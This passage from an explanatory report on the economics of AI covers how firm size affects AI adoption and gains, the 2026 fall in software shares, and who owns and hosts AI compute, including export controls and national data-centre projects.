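AI may also affect workers differently in different countries, even where they use it equally. Economists at the IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, because rich countries have more office work. But in a 2026 Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people in high-income countries gave lower estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could already do, by about ten percentage points, than people elsewhere. Most respondents were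 office workers, and about 30% were programmers, so the results can't be applied to farmers or shopkeepers. Office workers in poorer countries, though, may do more of the routine work that AI can take over completely. A programmer in Bengaluru who uses AI heavily and whose client pays by the hour could become more productive but earn less.

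## Established firms and newcomers that use AI

Firms in the same country also differ in how much they use AI and what they gain from it, and these differences could favour either small newcomers or large established companies.

### Cheap expertise and expensive reorganization

AI could help newcomers by lowering the fixed cost of expertise. A company that signs 500 contracts a year can employ its own lawyer for $150,000, or $300 a contract. A company that signs five might pay an outside lawyer $2,000 for each. If AI does the first reading and lawyers only check it, the cost might fall to $100 a contract for the large company and $400 for the small one, shrinking the gap between them from $1,700 to $300. The same could happen in bookkeeping, programming and design, and AI would then help small firms much as buying electricity from utilities did.

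Contracts are an easy case because a firm can use the result without changing anything else. Mamede (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* that AI raises productivity quickly only when a firm has good data on a task and systems that can feed the data to a model, and changes its routines so that somebody acts on the output. Predictive maintenance, for example, uses sensor readings to forecast when a machine will fail. Some firms in pilot projects cut maintenance costs by up to 38%, but they first had to install sensors, gather records of past failures and change how they stocked spare parts.

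Productivity often falls while a firm makes such changes and rises only later. A company with 400 machines can spread the cost more widely than a company with four, and it can more easily borrow enough to get through the decline. It may also have better data, since a firm with many customers learns more about what they want, improves its product and attracts still more customers.

Small firms can respond by specializing, and Mamede describes some that succeed with data from one narrow field. Newcomers also no longer have to collect public text themselves, because today's general models have already learned from a vast amount of it. Established firms' remaining advantage is in private records, such as a bank's history of which borrowers repaid.

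### AI use by size of firm

Large American firms are about twice as likely to use AI as the smallest ones. The Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any part of their work. In the results to early May 2026, about 37% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes, as did 32% of those with 100 to 249 and fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The gap had widened since December, because use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The gap remained in August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI (Poleg, *AI adoption by firm size*).

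These figures are not comparable with the 9.7% for August 2025 because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 paper based on a longer version of the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI and that they had 32% of all employees. The average firm using AI therefore had about twice as many employees as the average firm that did not. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI. But 57% of all firms using AI used it in three or fewer areas of their business, such as sales.

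The survey probably exaggerates the advantage of large firms, because a firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI. If every department independently has a 10% chance of using AI, a firm with one department has a 10% chance of counting as a user and a firm with five has a 41% chance, even though employees at both are equally likely to use it.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's records, rather than firms' own accounts, to study ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organizations. It matched accounts to financial data on American public companies and found that customers were larger and more valuable than other companies, and spent more on research and on sales and administration. The text ChatGPT produced for all enterprise customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from organizations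 that were already customers.

OpenAI employs or paid all five researchers, and the data cover only one product. A small company whose staff use ordinary ChatGPT accounts, or a large one that buys from Anthropic, could count as a non-adopter. The study is better evidence about which public companies bought that product early than about the gap between large and small firms.

### AI investment and the growth of firms

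The best-known study of what firms gain from AI, *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), covers the years before chatbots. It measured how much American public companies invested in AI by counting employees with the skills for it. The study used 180 million job advertisements to find which skills employers asked for alongside machine learning, then looked for them in the job histories of 535 million people.

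Between 2010 and 2018, when a company increased its share of AI workers by one standard deviation more than others (a fairly typical difference between companies), its sales rose by an additional 19.5%, its employment by 18.1% and its market value by 22.3%. Sales per worker did not change. The companies grew mainly by developing more products, and they hired people to make and sell them.

Babina and colleagues tested whether successful companies just had more money to spend on AI. They found that the companies had not been growing faster before they invested, and that the gains appeared two to three years afterwards. Some companies had long recruited from universities that were strong in AI research, so they could hire AI graduates more easily when demand for AI took off after 2012. The additional hiring predicted by these recruiting ties was also associated with faster growth.

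The gains were much larger for companies that were already big, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Babina and colleagues attribute this to large companies having more data. In those years, companies often needed scarce specialists to build AI models from their own records, which favoured large firms. Companies can now rent a model, so the same result may not hold for generative AI.

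*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a survey of research on AI in organizations, reports that Lu, Phillips and Yang found that AI made industries in China more concentrated between 2010 and 2020, while cloud computing, which lets a firm rent computers instead of buying them, made them less so. Generative AI is AI delivered through the cloud, so the finding could support a forecast of either more or less concentration.

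The same survey covers two French studies from 2025. In one, firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 had higher sales and more employees. The effect was positive for AI used in computer security but slightly negative for AI used in administration. The other found that productivity growth became more erratic in firms that used AI, mostly in those that bought it rather than developed it. Renting AI gives small firms access to it, but some may do worse as a result.

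Newer American evidence is less favourable to large firms than Babina's. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, dated adoption by when companies installed AI products. Companies that installed them then patented more than companies that had not, and other inventors cited their patents more often. The gains were not concentrated among large, well-funded or high-tech companies. Acharya and colleagues measure invention and Babina and colleagues measure growth, so both could be right if large companies are better at turning inventions into sales, as Teece's theory would suggest.

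Company size also seems to matter less for how deeply firms adopt AI outside the technology industry. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers large American companies, found that the technology companies using AI most deeply had far more employees than the others. The pattern was weaker in other industries, where companies mostly buy AI services instead of building them.

### Why help for weaker workers may not help weaker firms

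In many experiments, AI helped less experienced workers most, as it did among the customer support agents whom Goff describes. These results may not mean that AI will help weak firms catch up with strong ones, because a support agent has a much easier decision to make than a business owner. The agent has a customer with a known problem and a suggested reply that is usually good, while the owner has to decide which problem to work on, whether the advice suits the business and whether to spend money on it.

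*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month trial of AI advice with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and compared their revenues and profits with those of the others. They detected no average effect. But in the newest version of the paper, entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant (about 8% in an earlier version), while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

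If one shop earned $200 a month and another $100, those effects would change their earnings to $230 and $90. The stronger shop would then earn about 2.6 times as much as the weaker one, up from twice as much.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. This suggests that the weaker owners lacked business judgment, which an assistant that only gives advice can't supply.

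The trial's percentages come from splitting the sample into smaller groups, which makes them less precise than the overall comparison, and GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026. A newer assistant could do some of the work itself, such as keeping accounts or answering customers, and leave the owner fewer chances to choose badly, but it could also carry out a bad plan faster. Later experiments on workers have not produced one general answer either. Chatterji and colleagues review them and conclude that the gains depend on the worker, the task and how people check and use what AI produces.

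AI that helps weaker workers could even widen the gap between firms. A large company might have 1,000 average salespeople, while a small rival survives because its two founders are exceptionally good at selling. If AI brings average salespeople closer to the founders' standard, the small firm's main advantage shrinks, and the large company gains much more in total because it has far more people who improve.

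### The 2026 fall in software shares

In early 2026, investors priced in the forecast that AI would weaken established firms. The companies that seemed most at risk sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers use online and usually pay for by subscription. Two of the largest are Salesforce, whose programs track a company's customers, and ServiceNow, whose programs handle internal requests such as computer repairs.

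On 30 January Anthropic released additions to Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, that could automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, fell nearly 18%, while shares in LegalZoom fell 19.7% and those in RELX, a British provider of legal information, fell 14% (Reuters, *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, 2026).

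The Anthropic release that many accounts name as the trigger deepened a decline that had started two days earlier. By 5 February the index of American software and services companies had fallen for seven trading days in a row and lost about $1 trillion in value since 28 January, according to Singh and Ahmed of Reuters. Struta (2026), of S&P Global, found that a similar software index had lost more than 20% since the start of the year while the S&P 500 was flat.

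Investors mainly feared that customers would use AI to write their own software and cancel their subscriptions, and that customers would need fewer employees. Having fewer employees would reduce what customers spend because many software companies charge for each user. A customer with 200 users at $150 each pays $30,000 a month. If AI lets 120 people do the same work, the bill falls to $18,000 even though the customer still depends on the software. Indian IT firms that charge by the hour have the same problem.

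Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, reports that the software index fell more than 26% between late January and its low in April. On 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast of the industry's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%.

Some companies' shares fell again after the recovery. In late October ServiceNow reported higher revenue than analysts had expected, but its shares fell 19% because growth in new contracts was slowing, according to *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026). Salesforce shares fell 6% on the same news. On 17 November Salesforce fell another 9.45% without publishing any results, and by 20 November ServiceNow was down 42.8% for the year, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026).

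AI was only one of several explanations for the November fall. AktienCheck mentions a series of technology failures that had unsettled investors, and fund managers who were selling software shares to buy into Anthropic's stock market listing. Silverman's *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* adds reports of job cuts at Salesforce and a cyberattack involving some of its customers' data. The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers* suggests that investors were reacting to signs of Anthropic's progress in legal, financial and sales work.

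### Software revenues after the fall

Revenues at the two companies kept growing. Salesforce's rose 10.8% from a year earlier in the quarter to July and 13%, to $11.63 billion, in the quarter to October, according to MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) and Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). Its net income slipped from $2.09 billion to $2.03 billion. Salesforce forecast revenue growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter, and its shares fell more than 10% that evening.

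Salesforce's older business grew more slowly than the 13% total. In November 2025 the company bought Informatica, a data-management firm with about $1.6 billion in annual revenue, which probably added three or four percentage points to growth. Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the quarter that the next results will be compared with, so the purchase will add less to growth, which explains some of the weak forecast.

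Some analysts take these results as proof that the fear was mistaken. Henriques and Sonnenfeld (2026) call the sell-off a misguided panic in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*. Bill McDermott, who runs ServiceNow, argues that AI agents need business software to work with. To issue a refund, for example, an agent needs information on who the customer is, what they bought and who may approve the payment, which Salesforce's programs already hold.

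AI developers have mostly acted as if McDermott were right. The Law Gazette reports that on 24 February, three weeks after the worst of the fall in legal shares, Anthropic announced that Claude Cowork would connect to Salesforce, LegalZoom and DocuSign. Thomson Reuters, whose chief executive took part in the event, has used Anthropic's tools to rebuild its legal assistant. In December Salesforce launched a connection to ChatGPT. Security companies did even better, because customers wanted protection against attacks that use AI. Shares in CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks more than doubled during the year.

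Other observers think the damage has only been delayed. Customers often sign contracts for several years, so a company's revenue can keep growing after its customers start to lose interest. New contracts are an earlier sign of this, and they slowed at ServiceNow. Salesforce expected the revenue it had under contract for the next year to grow by 9%, but analysts had hoped for 11%. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said customers were signing longer contracts, which may show confidence in Salesforce but also postpones when they can leave. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

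Salesforce has also spent heavily to keep up. In the second half of 2026, it completed or announced purchases of the customer service companies Fin and Cresta and the marketing company Braze for a total of about $11.9 billion. The rating agency S&P lowered Salesforce's credit rating from A+ to A in early November, citing acquisitions and payments to shareholders. *The SaaS debt trap* (Messer, 2026) describes software companies' reaction to their collapsing valuations as a bubble of its own.

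The evidence from revenues so far favours the established companies, though contracts give some reason to doubt that this will last. Share prices have been a poor guide, since they supported opposite conclusions in April, October and November. Even if established companies do lose business, small newcomers may not be the ones to gain it. Business could instead move from one large company to another. The challenger that frightened investors was Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, and ServiceNow has been building an AI tool to win customers from Salesforce.

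### New firms and very small firms

If AI made expertise cheap enough to help newcomers, more people should be starting businesses. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start businesses in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023, but the pandemic and the move to online selling explain the increase better than AI does. Nearly all of it came in 2020 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many applications also never lead to a business with employees.

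There is better evidence that AI changes how new firms are organized. Kim and Koning (2026), cited by Chatterji and colleagues, found that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, have fewer layers of management and employ proportionally more engineers. A founder who needs fewer people needs less money from investors, which should make it easier to start a firm. But such firms might also stay small and create fewer jobs than successful start-ups used to.

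A few tiny firms already bring in a lot of revenue. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, reportedly had about 40 employees and $200 million in revenue in 2023. That is about $5 million per employee, compared with $2.4 million at Apple. But Midjourney sells AI, so its success is weak evidence of how a plumber or an accountant would do by using AI. It also rents the computers that do much of the work, and its headcount leaves out the people who work for the computers' owners.

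Very small technology companies also became valuable before generative AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp had 55 when Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for it in 2014. Both strengthened the largest company in their market. Fin and Cresta, which use AI to answer customers' questions, may do the same for Salesforce. A rise in successful small firms would therefore not by itself weaken large ones. The number of small firms that stay independent would be a more useful measure of whether large firms are losing their advantage.

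### How established firms can keep newcomers out

Established companies can also defend themselves through politics and the law. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that breakthroughs come from many competing experiments and that established firms can prevent those experiments. They lobby for longer patents and for licensing rules that newcomers struggle to meet. They make employees sign non-compete clauses, which bar people who leave from joining or starting a rival for some time. The largest technology companies have also bought stakes in promising AI start-ups.

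Licensing matters especially for AI because it can keep professionals' expertise profitable even when software can match it. If software can draft a will as well as a lawyer but the law allows only lawyers to give legal advice, the licence becomes the kind of scarce asset that Teece describes, and lawyers keep the profit. Complying with rules also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A $500,000 approval process takes 50% of a year's revenue from a firm with annual sales of $1 million and 0.05% from a firm with annual sales of $1 billion.

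Frey's evidence is mainly historical. He argues that American antitrust policy opened the computer and telephone industries to newcomers by pressing IBM to sell its software separately from its machines and by breaking up AT&T. He also attributes Silicon Valley's win over the Boston area to stronger competition among its firms. It probably helped that California's courts have long refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, so engineers there could take what they knew to a new firm.

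A government can produce the same result without being lobbied, as in China. Frey writes that licences, credit and contracts there increasingly go to large companies that officials consider politically reliable. Private firms such as the AI developer DeepSeek tend to be more inventive, but they have little legal protection if officials turn against them.

Some rules that burden newcomers exist to protect customers. Patients have good reason to want an AI system checked before it diagnoses them, and official approval may help a start-up win their trust. Frey's case is stronger on non-compete clauses, which protect employers more than customers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, tried to ban nearly all of them in 2024, but a court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect.

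## Where AI computing power is and who owns it

Most firms that use AI, large or small, run it on another company's chips. Engineers call these chips and the data centres that house them *compute*. AI developers need compute for training, when a model learns from data, and for inference, when the finished model responds to users.

### Location, ownership and use

*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. It draws on customs records and domestic production figures. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and a chip that does 2.3 times as many calculations a second counts as 2.3 H100s.

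China's share of AI computing power is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These five American companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone had about 25%, equal to some five million H100s, mostly in chips of its own design. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

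| Ranking | Leader | China |
|---|---|---|
| Country where the chips are, since 2022 | United States, 72% | about 10% |
| Nationality of the owner, end of 2025 | United States, at least 71% | just over 5% |
| Company, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | all Chinese companies together own less than any leading hyperscaler |

American companies build data centres abroad, so a Microsoft site in Kenya would count as Kenyan in the ranking by location and American in the ranking by ownership. The two figures for China differ partly because the ownership data leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding them would raise China's share from 5% to about 7.5%. Different dates and methods probably account for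 the rest of the difference. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% when measured by the electricity the chips need. The share is probably higher by this measure because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

Neither ranking measures who uses the compute. OpenAI rents most of its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Google and Meta use a lot of their compute to choose which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

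The ownership figures also go out of date quickly. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, about 60% of the compute sold by the end of 2026 was sold during that year. In the third quarter, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s. Not all of those will belong to Google, since Anthropic was planning to buy some. Still, the share held by Google, the largest owner, does not seem to be shrinking.

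### Five bottlenecks in the supply chain

Anyone who wants more compute depends on a few suppliers. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon design much of the rest. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

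AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. It comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the next step, called packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and memory side by side on a densely wired base. The scarcest input limits how many chips the industry can make. If there are enough processors for 100 chips, packaging for 80 and memory for 60, it can make 60.

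The finished chips need electricity. North American buyers wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, the equipment that connects a site to high-voltage lines. Some companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines beside the data centre, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold its output through 2028.

Countries that control one of these steps can earn a great deal from AI without hosting much of it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy), a June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that South Korea had no publicly known large AI data centre in operation. But South Korea sells the memory that all such data centres need. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) finds that Taiwan and Mexico account for about half of American trade in AI-related goods. This is Teece's rule applied to countries,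 since the income goes to whoever owns the part that others can't easily replace.

### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Some early electric industries settled near dams, and several countries with cheap energy now hope to attract data centres in the same way. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), by the World Bank economist Michael Lokshin, compares the cost of producing compute in 85 countries. Kyrgyzstan was the cheapest, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in building more. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which attract the most investment among developing countries, rank in the middle on cost.

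A simple calculation shows why electricity matters so little. Suppose that

- a chip costs $40,000, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300
- it lasts four years and is busy 80% of the time
- it draws 1.4 kilowatts.

Four years contain 35,040 hours, so the chip works for 28,032 of them and costs $1.43 for each.

| Cost per hour of use | Power at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour | Power at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour |
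|---|---|---|
| Chip | $1.43 | $1.43 |
| Electricity | $0.07 | $0.14 |
| Total | $1.50 | $1.57 |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by about 5%. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because of cooling and other equipment, which would bring the increase to about 9%. Including the cost of the servers and the building would make the increase smaller.

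Lokshin's model adds up the cost of electricity, hardware and buildings in each country, after removing energy subsidies. Hardware makes up about 90% of the total and costs much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20% between countries. The model then adds the cost of selling abroad. Training can happen anywhere, but inference from a distant data centre is slower, and Lokshin treats this delay much as Krugman and Venables treated freight. Lokshin also adds a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost to buyers of relying on a country whose laws or government they distrust. If compute costs $100 at home and $85 abroad, a premium of 18% cancels the saving.

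With these premiums in the model, developing countries export almost no compute to the rich countries of the OECD. That result is less certain than the finding about hardware, because distrust is hard to quantify. Some other inputs, including scores for each country's power grid quality, depend on Lokshin's judgement, according to the *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026). Kyrgyzstan also runs short of electricity in winter, which would discourage investors even if they trusted its courts.

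Borrowing costs are easier to measure. Lokshin estimates that a local company in a developing country may pay ten percentage points more for finance than a hyperscaler, which adds about $0.29 to the cost of each chip-hour. The example above gives the same answer. A company that pays off a $40,000 chip over four years owes $20,000 on average, so ten extra points of interest cost $2,000 a year, or about 29 cents for each of the 7,008 hours the chip is busy. That is four times what the company saves by paying half as much for electricity.

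A hyperscaler that builds abroad avoids much of this disadvantage because it brings its own cheap finance and customers. Google, for example, has committed $15 billion to India. Compute may therefore spread to more countries while the same companies still own it, much as Ford put factories in villages without shrinking his company.

### Why speed matters more than price

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion over its life, and they calculated how much of that value various setbacks would remove:

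| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State withdraws its usual tax breaks | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Each month of delay costs the data centre nearly $200 million that it would otherwise earn. After a project is approved, it takes about 22 months to get the first chips running in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the difference comes from waiting for a grid connection. If India could build as fast as the UAE, it would rank ahead of the United States, Finland and Canada in the model.

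*The Compute Coalition* relies mostly on public data and, more importantly, on the assumption that customers pay about $5 for an hour of one chip's time, more than three times the cost in the example above. While profits are that high, a company would rather get power soon than get it cheaply. If the price of compute fell, the price of electricity would matter more, as the paper itself points out. Energy Connects' *AI infrastructure is an energy decision before it is a technology decision* calls cheap, reliable power the most durable advantage in AI infrastructure, which could be right after the boom even if it is wrong now.

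### What a host region gains

Most of the money spent on a data centre goes to suppliers outside the place that hosts it. Bank of America estimates that chips, servers and other computer equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost. Armenia is installing 50,000 chips in a $4 billion project, and if the usual proportions apply, about $3.2 billion will go to foreign suppliers. The remaining $800 million must cover the building, the cooling and the electrical equipment, some of which Armenia will also have to import.

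Building a data centre employs many people for a year or two. Once the centre is running, it needs technicians, electricians and guards, but far fewer workers than a factory that cost as much to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that hosting data centres may also attract researchers, but this has not happened so far. OpenAI trains models in Abilene, Texas, while most of its researchers work in San Francisco. Kalyani and colleagues found that research jobs in earlier technologies also stayed near where those technologies began.

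Tax revenue is potentially the largest benefit, but governments often give it up to attract the project. The state tax breaks in the table above are worth $338 million to a single data centre. India offers data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday that could be worth more than $500 million to a site of the same size. A region that can offer a quick grid connection has less need to pay companies to come.

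Data centres can improve or strain the power supply. Didi Caldwell, who runs a firm that helps companies choose sites, argues in *From Railroads to AI* (Caldwell, 2026) that data centres are paying for power lines and substations that would otherwise have been built years later and that factories can use afterwards. But data centres and factories often compete for the same electricity, land and electricians. Caldwell warns that some regions will end up with higher costs and less room for other industry.

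The danger is greatest where power and water are already scarce. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that a small cluster of 1,024 Nvidia chips needs 1.57 megawatts in an efficient new data centre but 2.35 in a typical company facility in a hot country. Evaporative cooling in a hot climate also takes 1.8 to 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour the computers use, or 57,000–94,000 litres a day for that cluster.

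A government gains some control by hosting a data center. It can tax the operator, inspect the site and require that certain data stay in the country. It also has bargaining power because the company can't easily move the building. But it doesn't gain control of the models, which still belong to their developer and soon become outdated without the developer's updates.

### American export controls and China

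Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China generates almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, so chips rather than power are the main limit on its compute.

Epoch AI estimates that China's leading chip designer, Huawei, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Export controls help explain both gaps. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 it relied on foreign memory and on processors made by TSMC, which it had stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects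 the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The comparison overstates Huawei's weakness for some uses. Much of the work of answering users depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. If Huawei's newest chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. Even so, Huawei's largest known AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and $6.4 billion.

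It is harder to say how much of China's shortage the controls caused. China's share of compute has fallen, but American companies would have spent far more than Chinese ones even without the controls. China has also restricted its own supply. In 2025, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weaker chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

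The controls have also loosened. In December 2025 the American government approved sales to China of the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. IFP reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 by early March 2026, when it paused production to wait for Beijing's approval, and announced later that month that it would resume. Those chips alone would equal more than a quarter of Huawei's output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that H200 sales could significantly erode the American lead.

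China can build good models despite a shortage of compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that a country with limited compute can still concentrate enough of it on a few important projects. But the shortage limits how many companies can compete, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve.

### The Gulf projects

In May 2025 Saudi Arabia's state investment fund launched an AI company, Humain, which planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. In the UAE, the local company G42 is building a data-centre campus called Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank. Gulf governments can order state-owned utilities to connect such projects first, which is why the UAE was 3.5% ahead of the United States in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

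That estimate does not account for the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. By one estimate, the price of insuring $100 million of property in the region against war rose to $5 million, nineteen times the previous price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war, with a six-month delay, would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States, and a long one 7.8%. Alexander (2026) is more optimistic in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*.

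The Gulf also generates too little electricity to supply the world's AI computing. Its six monarchies generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States, and AI data centres may use hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. To catch up, it planned to build up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 AI chips each. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest. By December, OpenAI's site in Abilene was already running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. Construction of the gigafactories had not begun by June 2026.

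A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, so the EU's five planned gigafactories, with 500,000 chips in total, would cost $15–25 billion. The EU can afford that, but the plan is late, and it is small given that Nvidia alone sells millions of chips every year. Europe's grids are also slow to connect new data centres, which wait up to ten years in the Netherlands and up to seven in Germany. The wait in northern Virginia can also reach seven years, but an American developer can build in Texas instead. *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will still have only about 5% of world compute in 2031.

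### Building compute or buying access

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build compute together. They argue that the United States can't host all of it, because its grid is strained, local opposition is growing and some foreign customers are legally required to keep their data at home. Its allies could contribute Canadian hydropower, Australian sunshine, northern Europe's cool climate and a lot of capital. They would gain tax revenue, influence over the rules for AI and some protection against a foreign supplier cutting them off in a crisis. The paper suggests that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country or bloc bargaining power like that of OPEC, the oil exporters' group.

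Hosting AI data centres gives a country less leverage than oil gives OPEC members. Oil stays in the ground until its owner sells it, whereas AI chips need replacing every three to six years, and a company that distrusts its host can put the next generation elsewhere. A host government's threat to switch off the machines would therefore be most effective the first time. Most American allies would also depend on American chips and models wherever the data centres were. A domestic data centre protects a country if an undersea cable is damaged or a foreign cloud company serves its own market first, but it offers much less protection against the American government.

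The alternative is to rent compute, buy access to finished models and spend public money on using them. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), local data centres can bring growth and jobs, but only with affordable, reliable power and plenty of local demand. In the example above, a chip that is busy 80% of the time costs $1.43 per hour of use, but low demand raises that to $5.71 in a national data centre where the chip is busy 20% of the time. A country that rents pays only for the hours it needs.

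Few countries could afford to compete at the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of training a leading model in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars and projects that it will reach $1–3 billion by late 2027. But the compute needed to match any given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined government can train a model that performs as well as the previous year's best. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a modest national model for $8–14 million. A country can also spend less by adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, to local languages.

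History suggests that poorer countries would gain more from spending on the use of AI than on data centres. Comin and Mestieri found that after 1900 these countries fell behind mainly because they used new technologies less intensively, not because the technologies arrived late. A data centre that exports its compute does not by itself help local clinics, farms or shops use AI. In a country with frequent power cuts, it may even take electricity from the firms that would have to adopt AI.

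Buying access is risky because a supplier or its government can withdraw it, and nobody can stockpile AI services as they can oil. Contracts with several suppliers reduce this risk for ordinary business use. For military and intelligence work, where a government can't let a foreign company see the data, a small domestic data centre may be worth its higher cost.

For rich countries, the two policies compete for money less than they seem to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidize data centres, which private companies are eager to pay for, and to shorten the queues for permits and grid connections instead. Shorter queues would help not only a German data centre but, just as much, a German factory that wants to switch to electricity. Poorer countries have a harder choice, because they may have to build the power stations first.

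## AI developers, open-weight rivals and the price of AI

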